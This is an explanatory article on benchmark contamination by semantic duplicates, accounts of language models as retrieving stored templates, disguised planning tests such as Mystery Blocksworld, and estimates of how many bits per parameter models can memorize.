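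Some developers have started to filter training data by meaning. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a filter that combines string overlap, embedding similarity and a judging model. It removed about 0.09 percent of the post-training samples, and these matched 6.0 percent of the questions in 30 benchmarks. That is far below the rates for Olmo 3, but Nvidia searched only post-training data and looked for text derived from the benchmarks, such as paraphrases and translations. The Olmo 3 search also counted independently written problems that needed the same algorithm.

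Outsiders can't run any of these filters on a model whose training data is secret. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test the model instead. Putting a few items from a dataset into the prompt usually makes a model more confident about other items from that dataset, but may make it less confident if it has trained on the dataset. Spiesberger and colleagues doubt that memorization tests in general are suited to detecting semantic duplicates, since a model can benefit from a reworded problem without having memorized the original.

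### Fine-tuning on half of a benchmark

Finding duplicates doesn't establish that they raise scores, so Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect. They made duplicates of half the items in a benchmark, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on them, and tested it on both halves. They also gave it a control test from a related field to see whether any generalization was shallow.

Their cleanest case is MuSR, whose murder mysteries are long stories that a program builds from a tree of facts about two suspects. The search had found nothing like them in Olmo 3's data. To make duplicates, the researchers had a model write a new story from the same tree, sometimes after changing branches that did not affect the answer. For ZebraLogic, they reworded the puzzles, shuffled the clues or replaced categories (e.g. colours with shapes). For MBPP, they rephrased the tasks and had a model write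 different Python solutions.

| Benchmark | Duplicates | Before (%) | Seen half, after (%) | Unseen half, after (%) | Control test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 before, 27.7 after |
| MuSR | Semantic (three kinds) | 66.0 | 85.7 to 87.5 | 86.0 to 87.9 | 28.3 before, 28.3 to 29.8 after |
| ZebraLogic | Exact | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 before, 49.5 after |
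| ZebraLogic | Semantic (four kinds) | 36.9 | 28.0 to 39.2 | 28.4 to 36.8 | 50.1 before, 49.3 to 50.7 after |
| MBPP | Exact | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 before, 49.2 after |
| MBPP | Semantic | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 before, 67.0 after |

Training on reworded MuSR mysteries improved the model's score on those mysteries no more than on mysteries it had never seen in any form. The 20-point gain therefore can't come from memorized answers. The model must have learned something about how to solve MuSR mysteries in general, which supports the practice claim.

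Much of what Olmo 3 learned probably came from the solutions in the fine-tuning data. Each mystery was paired with step-by-step reasoning by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model that scores 91.6 percent on MuSR. Olmo 3 reached 86 to 87 percent with that reasoning, and 81 to 83 percent in a shorter run with reasoning by GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84.0 percent. Both times, it scored slightly below the model that wrote the reasoning. Text on the web rarely comes with solutions this good, so duplicates that get into training data by accident may not raise scores as much.

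On ZebraLogic, exact copies raised scores on both halves, but semantic duplicates hardly helped, and combining all three changes lowered accuracy by more than eight points. The researchers suggest that so many changes moved the puzzles too far from the test. Olmo 3 had also already trained on about half of these puzzles, so the "unseen" half was not really new to it.

On MBPP, exact copies mostly taught the model those particular items, while varied solutions to the same tasks helped on both halves. The exact-copy scores on the two halves, 63.0 and 48.8 percent, are what one would expect from memorization. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* reports a similar result for models of up to 344 million parameters, pretrained on web data with added copies of the MATH benchmark's test problems. It attributes their higher scores to memorization rather than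 generalization. A model has less to gain from memorizing exact wording when it trains on semantic duplicates.

### Do similar texts help as much as duplicates?

Training on text about a similar topic is evidently not enough to raise the scores. Spiesberger and colleagues tested this by also fine-tuning Olmo 3 on the training texts that were closest to each benchmark by cosine similarity but were not duplicates. MuSR accuracy stayed between 65.3 and 68.6 percent, MBPP rose only from 46.4 to 48.8 percent, and ZebraLogic fell from 36.9 to 22.9 percent.

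This comparison is weaker for MuSR than it sounds, because the closest texts had a similarity of only about 0.4 and none was a MuSR-style mystery. It shows that loosely related text doesn't help, but new mysteries of the same kind might still help as much as duplicates. The equal scores on the two halves suggest that they would.

The control tests could miss a real improvement in reasoning. The control for MuSR was TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles on which Olmo 3 scores near chance. The model may get better at detective reasoning and still not solve more of these puzzles, so the flat score is poor evidence that nothing transferred. The control for ZebraLogic was ARC Challenge, whose school science questions have little to do with logic grids. The researchers call flat control scores only weak evidence against transfer and recommend controls on which the model scores well above chance.

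MBPP had the best control, and there the gain did transfer to another benchmark. After training on semantic duplicates of MBPP, accuracy on HumanEval, another set of short Python problems, rose from 55.3 to 67.0 percent. That is more than the gain on MBPP's own unseen half. Each HumanEval score has a standard error of almost four points, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but training on exact copies produced no gain. *Soft contamination* suggests that the model had to generalize somewhat to learn the varied solutions.

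This looks like real transfer, though between similar tasks, since HumanEval and MBPP both test the writing of small Python functions. A sceptic could call them one kind of task, but couldn't then treat a gain limited to one benchmark as a sign of shallow generalization, because that limit would depend on how people had sorted the problems into benchmarks.

### Training at a realistic rate

The fine-tuning data in those experiments consisted entirely of duplicates, so Spiesberger and colleagues also tried a proportion based on what they had found in Olmo 3's data. For a given MBPP item, about 40 percent of the closest 0.1 percent of texts were duplicates, or about 4 in every 10,000 texts. They took 10,000 ordinary post-training examples and replaced 500 of them with semantic duplicates of MuSR mysteries, four for each of the 125 mysteries in the seen half. For comparison, they trained each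 model separately on the 10,000 ordinary examples alone and on a mixture with 500 exact copies of the mysteries.

| Base model | Unseen half, no duplicates (%) | Unseen half, semantic duplicates (%) | Unseen half, exact copies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

After ten passes through the data, semantic duplicates raised scores on the unseen mysteries by 10 to 11 points in all three models, compared with training on ordinary examples alone. Each difference was statistically significant. The Olmo 3 result is the least secure, because there was no difference after five passes and part of the later gap arose when the model trained without duplicates fell from 57.4 to 51.0 percent. The Qwen models already showed a significant advantage by the fifth pass.

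Each mystery has two suspects, so a model that guesses gets about 50 percent. All three models started between 50 and 56 percent. The duplicates therefore raised their scores from roughly chance to moderate, much as practice questions did for the older models on MMLU.

The word "realistic" describes the rate of duplicates for a single item better than the total. Because the researchers duplicated 125 mysteries at once, one example in 20 was a murder mystery. If each of MBPP's 257 problems had duplicates at a rate of 4 in 10,000, they would make up 10 percent of Olmo 3's training data. That is hard to believe unless many texts count as duplicates of several problems, which may well be true of MBPP because it has more than one task about finding the common elements of two lists. MuSR has no natural duplicates in the data, and duplicates of CodeForces problems are much rarer than MBPP's. The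 experiment shows how MBPP's level of contamination could affect a different benchmark, but it doesn't measure how contamination has affected MuSR scores.

### From small models to the largest ones

The ten passes matter too, because a large pretraining run may use most of its text only once or a few times. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* reports that a model can forget test items it has seen 144 times if its training data is more than five times what the "Chinchilla" rule recommends for a model of its size. Many current models exceed that. The paper also estimates that Llama 3 405B had forgotten the examples from the start of its training. Duplicates early in pretraining may therefore add little to a final score, but a model has little time to forget duplicates in post-training, which comes last. A model might also forget a particular problem but keep the method it learned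 from many similar ones.

Spiesberger and colleagues think some of the differences probably make their estimates too low for the largest models. Developers of these models use more text than Olmo 3's did, and many deliberately generate rephrased versions of existing text, which creates large numbers of semantic duplicates. The researchers also couldn't examine the tasks that leading developers build for reinforcement learning. Nobody outside those companies can check either point. The only replications so far seem to be the researchers' own, on the two Qwen models.

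The paper also argues that growing contamination explains part of the recent rise in benchmark scores. That is plausible, but the search covered only one model's training data at one point in time. Measuring how much contamination contributed to the rise would require running the same search on older and newer training sets and comparing the results with the scores of the models trained on them.

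The researchers warn that readers could easily mistake their work for a debunking. They call benchmark gains "confounded (and so partially shallow)" rather than illusory, and the HumanEval result supports that distinction. They add that it would be unfair to single out Olmo 3 as unusually contaminated, since they could find the duplicates only because its developers had published the data.

In a funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors support research, the project's organisers outlined an experiment that could also work when the training data is secret. They would write a large set of new problems, publish half, wait until developers had probably trained on it, and then test models on the unpublished half.

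## How stored templates could answer new questions

Olmo 3's gains on murder mysteries that weren't in its training data can't have come from stored answers. According to retrieval accounts, a model succeeds on such questions by retrieving a stored solution pattern that resembles the question and adjusting it to fit.

### Three accounts of retrieval

François Chollet's *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (2023) starts with word2vec, a 2013 program that gave every word a vector based on the words that appeared near it. Its developers found that they could do arithmetic with the vectors. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a point close to "queen", so one fixed vector worked as a small function that turned male nouns into female ones. Chollet proposes that language models contain millions of much more complex functions, which he calls *vector programs*. One of them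 might rewrite a text in a given style.

Chollet compares the model to a database of these programs and the prompt to a search query. Part of the prompt is the *program key*, which selects a program, and the rest is the program's input. In a request to rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare, the key is "rewrite this in the style of", and the inputs are "Shakespeare" and the poem. Unlike an ordinary database, this one is a continuous space in which neighbouring programs do similar things, and the model can use points between the stored ones. A user can therefore retrieve programs that training did not store, although some of the results will be wrong or meaningless. Chollet presents this as a mental model and advises readers to keep others in mind.

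Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, describes *approximate retrieval*, which involves no stored programs. Because a language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word, it can produce new sentences and may fail to reproduce existing ones exactly. Kambhampati contrasts this with reasoning from first principles, which can establish that an answer is right. His example is the interview question about why manhole covers are round. Interviewers may have learned something about the first candidates they asked, but a good answer now mostly shows that the candidate has prepared.

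*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, from April 2026, claims that a model succeeds if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. It doesn't describe a mechanism for this. It bases the claim on models having more training data than people and being worse at generalizing from it.

Different evidence would count against each account. Chollet's would be weakened if a model solved a task with no stored program nearby. Evidence against Kambhampati's would have to show that the model has a dependable procedure, since a correct answer could be a good guess. The lookup-table theory concerns only which tasks models succeed at, and it could be right about that even if models had no vector programs.

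### From the prompt to the answer

Consider the train problem with new numbers, in which the stations are 420 kilometres apart and the trains travel at 60 and 80 kilometres an hour. On Chollet's picture, a model might answer it as follows:

1. The words about two trains leaving at the same time and travelling towards each other act as the program key. They lead to a part of the space that training on many meeting problems has shaped.
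2. The prompt doesn't match any stored pattern exactly, so the model uses a blend of the nearest ones. Some may be about walkers or ships, but they share the rule "distance divided by the sum of the speeds".
3. The numbers 420, 60 and 80 fill the gaps in that rule.
4. The model writes "60 + 80 = 140" and then "420 / 140 = 3", one word fragment at a time. Each fragment becomes part of the prompt for the next.

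This process should fail when the prompt leads to the wrong neighbour. If the original trains travel in the same direction and the faster one starts 300 kilometres behind, the wording is almost the same, but the right rule divides by the difference of the speeds, which gives 30 hours instead of two. The process should also fail in the invented world where only the faster train closes the gap.

Blending can also produce a right answer without the full calculation. In the problem with the late trains, the trains are half an hour late on average. If both are treated as leaving at 12:30, the usual rule gives a meeting time of 2:30, which is correct. The shortcut works because the meeting time rises in proportion to each delay.

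The shortcut fails if the speed varies instead. Suppose one train always travels at 80 kilometres an hour and the other is equally likely to travel at 40 or 100. The second train's average speed is 70, so the shortcut gives two hours. But the trains meet after either two and a half hours or an hour and 40 minutes, an average of two hours and five minutes. A correct answer would be better evidence that a model had worked through the cases, although textbooks often warn about averaging speeds.

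A rare task can still be easy for a retrieval system if it splits into common ones, as the late-train problem does. Once a model has written down the four meeting times, they are part of the prompt, and averaging them is a familiar task. *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* grants that recent models have a basic ability to split tasks this way. If models could split every task, however, the theory would rule nothing out, because any calculation consists of simple steps that the training data covers. The theory therefore needs to specify which splits a model can find.

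### Rarity against difficulty

The lookup-table theory's most distinctive prediction is that rarity matters more, relative to difficulty, for models than for people. A system that retrieves solutions should do well on a hard task that many people have written about and badly on an easy task that few have written about. People have read far less, so they have to work things out more often, and difficulty should affect them more. The predicted difference is only one of degree, since people also rely on stored patterns, as chess players do.

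In symbols, let $p$ be the chance of success on a task, $D$ its difficulty and $R$ its rarity:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a - bD - cR$$

Here $a$ sets the general level of success, while $b$ and $c$ measure how much difficulty and rarity, respectively, reduce it. The theory predicts that the ratio $c/b$ is larger for models than for people on the same tasks. Under the stronger "if and only if" version, only similar training tasks matter, so $b$ should be zero for models once $R$ measures similarity properly.

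Most tasks can't test this, because hard tasks also tend to be rare. The useful ones are hard but common, or easy but rare. Comparing chess with "chmess", a variant with altered rules, works because the two games should be about equally difficult for a beginner, but only chess has centuries of commentary.

*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* suggests that models fail at long tasks because those tasks are more likely to contain a rare step. If each step has a 99 percent chance of being covered, a 10-step task has about a 90 percent chance of being fully covered, and a 100-step task has about a 37 percent chance. Models would then fail more often at tasks that take people longer, even if difficulty itself had no effect. A fair test therefore has to compare tasks of the same length.

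### Planning problems under disguise

Chmess changes the rules of chess, so someone who plays it poorly may be struggling with the new rules. Kambhampati's group used a cleaner comparison that keeps the rules and changes only the names.

Blocksworld is a standard planning exercise in which the solver moves blocks one at a time until they form the required stacks. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Mystery Blocksworld, a version that disguises the names of actions and relations. For example, "stack a on b" might become "xq7 r t", with the same replacement throughout. The legal moves and the shortest plans stay the same, so a conventional planning program is unaffected, but a system that depends on familiar wording should do much worse. GPT-3 and two other models of the time found the shortest plan for at most 1.3 percent of the disguised problems.

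*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested models on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 210 of the ordinary problems and one of the disguised ones, which seemed to confirm the retrieval account. When the prompt also included the translation back into ordinary names, GPT-4 still solved only 10 percent of the disguised problems. This counts against the idea that a model can do a task if the task splits into common parts. With the translation, GPT-4 only had to replace words and then solve ordinary Blocksworld, so it should have come much closer to its usual 35 percent. It evidently couldn't combine the two steps reliably.

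The results changed with *reasoning models*, which write a long intermediate text before they answer and are trained by rewarding correct answers. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 587 of the ordinary problems and 317 of the disguised ones. Valmeekam and colleagues then made a new disguise from random strings, in case the old one had leaked into the training data, and o1-preview solved 224 problems in that form. Since the new prompts also used a formal planning language instead of English, the drop doesn't prove a leak. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a fuller evaluation, reports that o1-preview solved 52 percent of 200 disguised problems about delivering packages.

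o1-preview also did worse on harder problems. It solved only 24 percent of 110 Blocksworld problems with ordinary names and plans of at least 20 steps. These problems had up to 20 blocks, so they may also have been less like anything in its training data.

### Newer models on harder problems

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports a larger version of the test, and a 2026 revision added Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test used 45 newly generated tasks in each of eight planning domains, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. The disguised versions used random strings as the names of actions, relations and objects. The models had one attempt at each task and no tools, and a separate program checked every plan.

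| Solver | Tasks | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, disguised names | Disguised as a share of ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 600 small Blocksworld | 210 | 1 | 0.5% |
| o1-preview | 600 small Blocksworld | 587 | 317 | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 600 small Blocksworld | 582 | 256 | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 360 in eight domains | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 360 in eight domains | 157 | 93 | 59% |
| GPT-5 | 360 in eight domains | 205 | 152 | 74% |
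| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 360 in eight domains | 245 | 231 | 94% |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 360 in eight domains | 234 | 234 | 100% |

Not all language models fail as GPT-4 did. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved almost as many disguised tasks as a planner that had won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. Familiar names still helped Gemini. Without them, it wrote much more intermediate text, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens.

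A defender of the retrieval account could reply that Gemini recognized the disguised problems, since its intermediate text often named the original domain. For example, it identified Sokoban from a grid with objects to push. If Gemini then translated the problem back, it was splitting a rare task into common ones, as the lookup-table theory allows.

Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini named the disguised domain in Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never in the other four. The disguise reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the domains it named and from 141 to 134 in the ones it didn't, so recognizing the domain doesn't seem to explain why its performance fell so little. Gemini may have recognized some domains without naming them, but on the simplest version of that explanation, its total should have fallen more in the domains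 it didn't name.

The defender could still point to general planning patterns. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from scratch, a well-known method that works for any number of blocks. If a model applies a stored method like this to hundreds of blocks with meaningless names, an advocate of coverage can say it retrieved the method, while an advocate of generalization can say it learned a procedure. The results count against retrieval that depends on surface wording, which the disguise was meant to detect.

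Models without this kind of training remain sensitive to names. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, on the same 40 Blocksworld problems repeatedly, replacing a larger share of the names each time.

| Share of names replaced | Valid plans |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
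| 100% | 40.0% |

With only 40 problems, the small differences between neighbouring rows mean little, but the overall drop is large. Each problem kept the same structure, so greater structural difficulty can't explain the drop. The researchers counted an action as a failure if its name didn't belong to the renamed version, so some failures may be mistakes in copying strange strings rather than in planning.

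The prediction about rarity requires that the disguise hurt models more than it hurts people. None of these experiments fully tests this, because they compare models with a conventional planner and not with people, who would probably find random strings tiring too.

### What Chollet and Kambhampati now say

Chollet's account changed with OpenAI's o3 in December 2024. In February 2024, he had described language models as a big curve fitted to data that worked by memorization and interpolation, which helped with known tasks but not with new ones. After o3 did well on his ARC puzzles, he wrote that it could adapt to new tasks in a way earlier GPT models could not. A few weeks later he called passing that test a sign of "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to handle unfamiliar situations. These statements appear on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog.

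He still thought that a model producing a single answer struggled with novelty. His explanation for o3 was that it searched among many possible chains of intermediate text, probably with another model judging which were promising. Each chain is a program written in ordinary language that can combine stored knowledge in a new way. For the train problem with a changed rule, such a system could draft the familiar solution, reject it for conflicting with the stated rule, and try another.

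Chollet said at the time that he could only speculate about how o3 worked. DeepSeek-R1, whose training method is public, gives some reason to doubt that a separate search is necessary. Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025) point out in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* that R1 generates its intermediate text the way any language model does. It still solved 256 of the 600 small disguised problems. R1 may do something like a search within one long text, by trying and abandoning approaches, but that differs from an outside procedure that compares many texts.

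Kambhampati and colleagues put more weight on reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the model's final answers. They describe this training as gradually compiling reasoning into retrieval. At first the checker separates good plans from bad ones, but after enough training the model produces good plans more often by itself. This works only if some early attempts succeed. They also expect a model trained on problems of one size to become less reliable on much larger ones.

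Because a model's own successful attempts become part of its training data, the coverage view can account for some of the new results. This also makes coverage harder to check, since developers may generate millions of such attempts and publish none. Models are expected to be weaker on larger problems, but they can now solve much larger ones than o1-preview could. Corrêa and colleagues report valid plans of more than 200 steps from several models, including one of 1,729 steps that GPT-5 produced in a domain about an elevator. That domain is repetitive, so the plan's length overstates how hard it was to find.

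Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine (*Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, 2026) that reasoning models fall between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. In 2024 his group had called o1 an "approximate reasoner", in contrast to the approximate retrievers before it. He now compares the text these models produce before answering to people mumbling to themselves to jog their memory. The words don't have to describe the solution, as long as they make the right continuation more likely. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) similarly suggests that this text serves as an addition to the prompt, but calls the idea speculative.

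His evidence includes experiments on small models in which incorrect or irrelevant intermediate text worked as well as correct text. Researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could work too. These results are good reason not to treat the text as an accurate record of what a model does, but they are weaker evidence that the model retrieves stored patterns. Dots contain no hint about which pattern to retrieve, so they may help by giving the model more computation before it answers.

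Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects this view. He told Quanta Magazine that the model reasons as a person would, and he attributed some well-known failures reported in Apple's research to a quirk in how now-obsolete models were trained. Outsiders can't determine who is right from the intermediate text, because OpenAI doesn't publish it in raw form.

### Extrapolation directed by the prompt

*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* calls its middle position *context-directed extrapolation*. Training gives a model many expectations, or *priors*, about how texts continue. The prompt directs the model to the relevant priors, and the model extends them to the case at hand. In Chollet's early account, models interpolate between known programs, but in this one they can go beyond the range of their examples.

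Its main argument against parroting is an altered arithmetic problem. The prompt gives "1 + 3 = 5" and "7 + 12 = 20", then "8 + 3 =". On the web, "8 + 3 =" is nearly always followed by 11, but a model answers 12 because the two examples follow the rule a + b + 1. Learning a task from examples in the prompt, without changing the model's internal numbers, is called *in-context learning*.

The example rules out a model that only repeats the most common continuation of the last few words, but it is compatible with the richer accounts of retrieval, because the whole prompt can act as the query. Addition is common, and so are puzzles in which every answer is off by the same amount. A system that blended those two patterns would also give 12.

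Other experiments cited in the paper remove more of the familiar content. When a prompt contains a random word fragment A followed by another, B, and later repeats A, models tend to continue with B. There is no reason to expect that random pair in the training data, so the models must be applying a general copying pattern. Yet they do this less well when the fragments are rare in the pretraining data. This fits the prediction about rarity unusually well, because the task itself is no harder with rare fragments. It also suggests that a model can have a general procedure whose reliability depends on how well the training data covers the fragments, in which case neither "retrieval" nor "generalization" fully describes its success.

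The paper concludes that models can't work out a generalization that neither their training nor the prompt has pointed to. It argues that this limit also applies to reasoning models, because intermediate text is only a more effective way of directing them to the right priors. Some of its evidence is GPT-4's sharp drop in performance on Mystery Blocksworld, which no longer represents what models can do. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced the ordinary names in planning tasks and gave the models worked examples only from other planning domains, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved most of the tasks it had solved with ordinary names. One possible reply is that post-training had supplied priors about planning in general, but checking this would require training data that Google hasn't published.

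## What storage and counting limits rule out

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could talk about anything without working anything out. Its builders write down every sensible conversation that fits into, say, an hour. When someone types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and replies with its next line. Block argued that this machine would have no intelligence however well it talked, so good conversation alone can't prove intelligence.

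The table would be too large to build. If ten sensible words could follow at every point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ sensible conversations of just 100 words, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. This doesn't refute Block's argument, which only requires the machine to be possible in principle. But a language model fits on a few disks, so it can't have a stored reply for every conversation.

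The coverage view requires models to retain enough of their training data, or enough patterns from it, to answer a test's questions, but it doesn't require such a table. Whether models can retain that much depends partly on their memorization capacity.

### Measuring capacity with random strings

It is hard to measure memorization on ordinary text, because a model can often predict text that it hasn't stored. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a training question that asks for 2¹⁰⁰. A model that produces the right 31-digit answer may have memorized it or may have done the multiplication. To remove this ambiguity, they trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. Their method was as follows:

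1. They generated strings of 64 tokens, choosing each token at random from 2,048 possibilities. Recording one such choice takes log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a string contains 704 bits.
2. They trained a model on the strings.
3. They calculated how many bits it takes to describe the strings with the model's help. A token to which the model assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits.
4. They subtracted this from the original number of bits. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one half, a string takes 64 bits instead of 704, so the model holds 640 bits about it.
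5. They repeated this with larger datasets until the total stopped rising, and took the highest total as the model's capacity.

A model with 6.86 million parameters stored at most 25.1 million bits, the content of about 35,700 strings. Capacity grew roughly in proportion to model size, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These figures are lower bounds on capacity, since training may not find the most efficient way to store the strings.

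For ordinary text, Morris and colleagues separate what a model has learned about a particular dataset from what it has learned about the process that produces such data. They call the first *unintended memorization* and the second generalization. The definition is:

$$\text{mem}_U(X, \hat\Theta, \Theta) = H(X \mid \Theta) - H(X \mid (\Theta, \hat\Theta))$$

- $X$ is the dataset.
- $\Theta$ is the process that produces such data.
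- $\hat\Theta$ is the trained model.
- $H(X \mid \Theta)$ is the number of bits it takes to describe the dataset to someone who already knows the process.
- $H(X \mid (\Theta, \hat\Theta))$ is the number it takes if that person also has the trained model.

Nobody knows the true process that generates web text, so a reference model trained on much more text stands in for it. If the reference model needs 100 bits to describe a sentence and the trained model needs 60, the unintended memorization is 40 bits. A reference model that can do arithmetic needs very few bits for the answer to 2¹⁰⁰, so a correct answer from the trained model would hardly count as memorization.

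On web text without duplicates, unintended memorization rose with the size of the dataset until the model's capacity was full. With more text, memorization fell and the model became better at predicting new text. The researchers suggest that a model without room to store each text separately has to use the same stored information for many texts, which leads it to general patterns. Models trained on the largest datasets, when given the first half of a training text, completed it about as often as they completed texts from outside the training set, so reproducing a text doesn't prove that a model stored it.

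Models still memorized some texts when the dataset far exceeded their capacity. In one model with 20 million parameters, 17 of the 20 most strongly memorized texts contained passages in languages other than English, which were rare in its data. The model could reproduce one Japanese passage given only its first token. A model might likewise memorize an unusual test question even if it doesn't memorize most of its training data.

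### Why the estimates differ

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people and found a storage capacity of about 2 bits per parameter. They chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer at random, which comes to about 47 bits per person. The wording varied between biographies, but the measurement counts only the facts, so a biography's length doesn't affect the total.

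To reach 2 bits, each fact had to appear 1,000 times in training. Repetition mattered even more when the training data included worthless text. With seven worthless tokens for every useful one, the capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced that loss to a factor of two. A model trained on the web may therefore store a widely copied benchmark question far better than it stores its training data on average.

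Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found a capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter. Their models had between about 5,600 and 20,700 parameters and learned to match random inputs with random labels. They counted only the labels, whereas the random-string experiment counted every token. They also used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and strong weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero. Both discourage memorization. Any of these differences could account for the lower figure.

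| Material | Conditions | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings | Long training, 16-bit parameters | About 3.6 |
| Invented biographies | 1,000 exposures to each fact | 2 |
| Invented biographies | 100 exposures to each fact | 1 |
| Invented biographies | Parameters cut to 4 bits after training | 0.7 |
| Random labels | Very small models, dropout and weight decay | 0.785 |

So a figure for bits per parameter depends on the data and training procedure as well as the model. It also doesn't determine whether a model will memorize or generalize. Song and Ye tested this with division on a clock whose number of hours is prime. On a seven-hour clock, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 = 10, which is the same as 3 on that clock. They trained models on half of the division problems for a given clock and tested them on the rest.

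Many small models had more than enough room to store the training answers but learned to solve new problems without delay. Larger models fitted the training answers first and solved new problems only later, a delay known as *grokking*. The researchers' explanation is that larger models memorize faster, so they can store the answers before they find the rule. Models therefore don't need to run out of storage to generalize, although running out may encourage it.

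On the 113-hour clock, the training answers come to about 43,000 bits. Some models were slightly too small to store that much by the 0.785 estimate, but still got nearly all the problems right in both halves, so they must have found something more compact than a list of answers. But the task has a single exact rule, which makes it much easier to compress than most of what people ask of language models.

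### How much fits in 29 billion bits

Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. The calculations below use these sizes for illustration, since nobody has measured the capacity of such a model directly. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 28.8 billion bits (3.6 gigabytes), or about 0.002 bits per training token.

The model can't store its training data verbatim. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) cites a scaling law in which even a perfect model of the language would have an average uncertainty of about 2.3 bits per token. At that rate, an exact copy of 15 trillion tokens would take about 35 trillion bits on top of perfect knowledge of the language, or 1,200 times the model's capacity.

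The same capacity looks ample for other purposes. Suppose a template takes 10,000 bits, or about 1,250 characters of uncompressed text, and a test question with its answer takes 1,000 bits. MMLU has roughly 14,000 test questions.

| Bits per parameter | Total capacity | Bits per training token | Templates that would fit | Share needed for 14,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 28.8 billion bits | 0.002 | 2.9 million | 0.05% |
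| 2 | 16 billion bits | 0.001 | 1.6 million | 0.09% |
| 0.785 | 6.3 billion bits | 0.0004 | 630,000 | 0.22% |

Even by the lowest estimate, a model has enough capacity to store a whole benchmark, so capacity limits don't rule out contamination. They don't rule out template retrieval either. A model also has to store grammar and facts, but if only 1 percent of the largest total were available for templates, about 29,000 would still fit. Storage limits would rule out template retrieval only for a test shown to need more templates than that, and nobody knows how many any test needs.

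The case against verbatim storage is also weaker for larger models. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters would hold 5.8 trillion bits, or about 0.4 bits per token of the same text. That is a sixth of what an exact copy would need, and a larger corpus would widen the gap, but a model of that size could still hold very many individual documents.

Storage limits restrict facts more than methods. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, points out that a model can't work out the year an obscure contest began, so it has to store the year. A method can be short and still work for any number of questions. "Distance divided by the sum of the speeds" takes up less space than a list of answers to a few dozen train problems.

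Li tested this difference with 1,400 factual questions, many about little-known institutions and researchers. Across 93 models with published sizes, larger models answered more questions correctly. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, even though small models have rapidly caught up with older, larger ones on reasoning benchmarks. The selection of questions may exaggerate the effect of size, because Li dropped those that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one didn't. The lack of improvement over time is harder to explain that way, and it suggests that small models' recent gains on reasoning tests don't come from storing more facts. The gains could come from better templates or more practice.

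### Counting combinations of skills

Another argument compares the number of possible tasks with the size of the training data. Arora and Goyal describe a mathematical model in which understanding a passage takes a few skills, drawn at random from a long list. With 10,000 skills, there are about 4 × 10¹⁴ groups of four, 28 times the number of tokens in a 15-trillion-token corpus. If each passage uses one group, a language model competent at even a tenth of the groups must be competent at some that its training data didn't contain.

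They also prove, under several assumptions, that competence at groups of skills should improve almost as fast as competence at single skills. One is that published scaling laws hold, so increasing a model's scale tenfold roughly halves its avoidable prediction error. A model ten times larger should then be about as good at pairs of skills as the original was at single skills, and a model a hundred times larger should be about as good at groups of four.

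The theorem applies only to passages from the same distribution as the training data. A combination can be in-distribution even if it never appears in the training data, such as a familiar word problem about trains with new numbers. The argument therefore shows that models must handle unseen combinations, but not that they can handle unfamiliar kinds of task.

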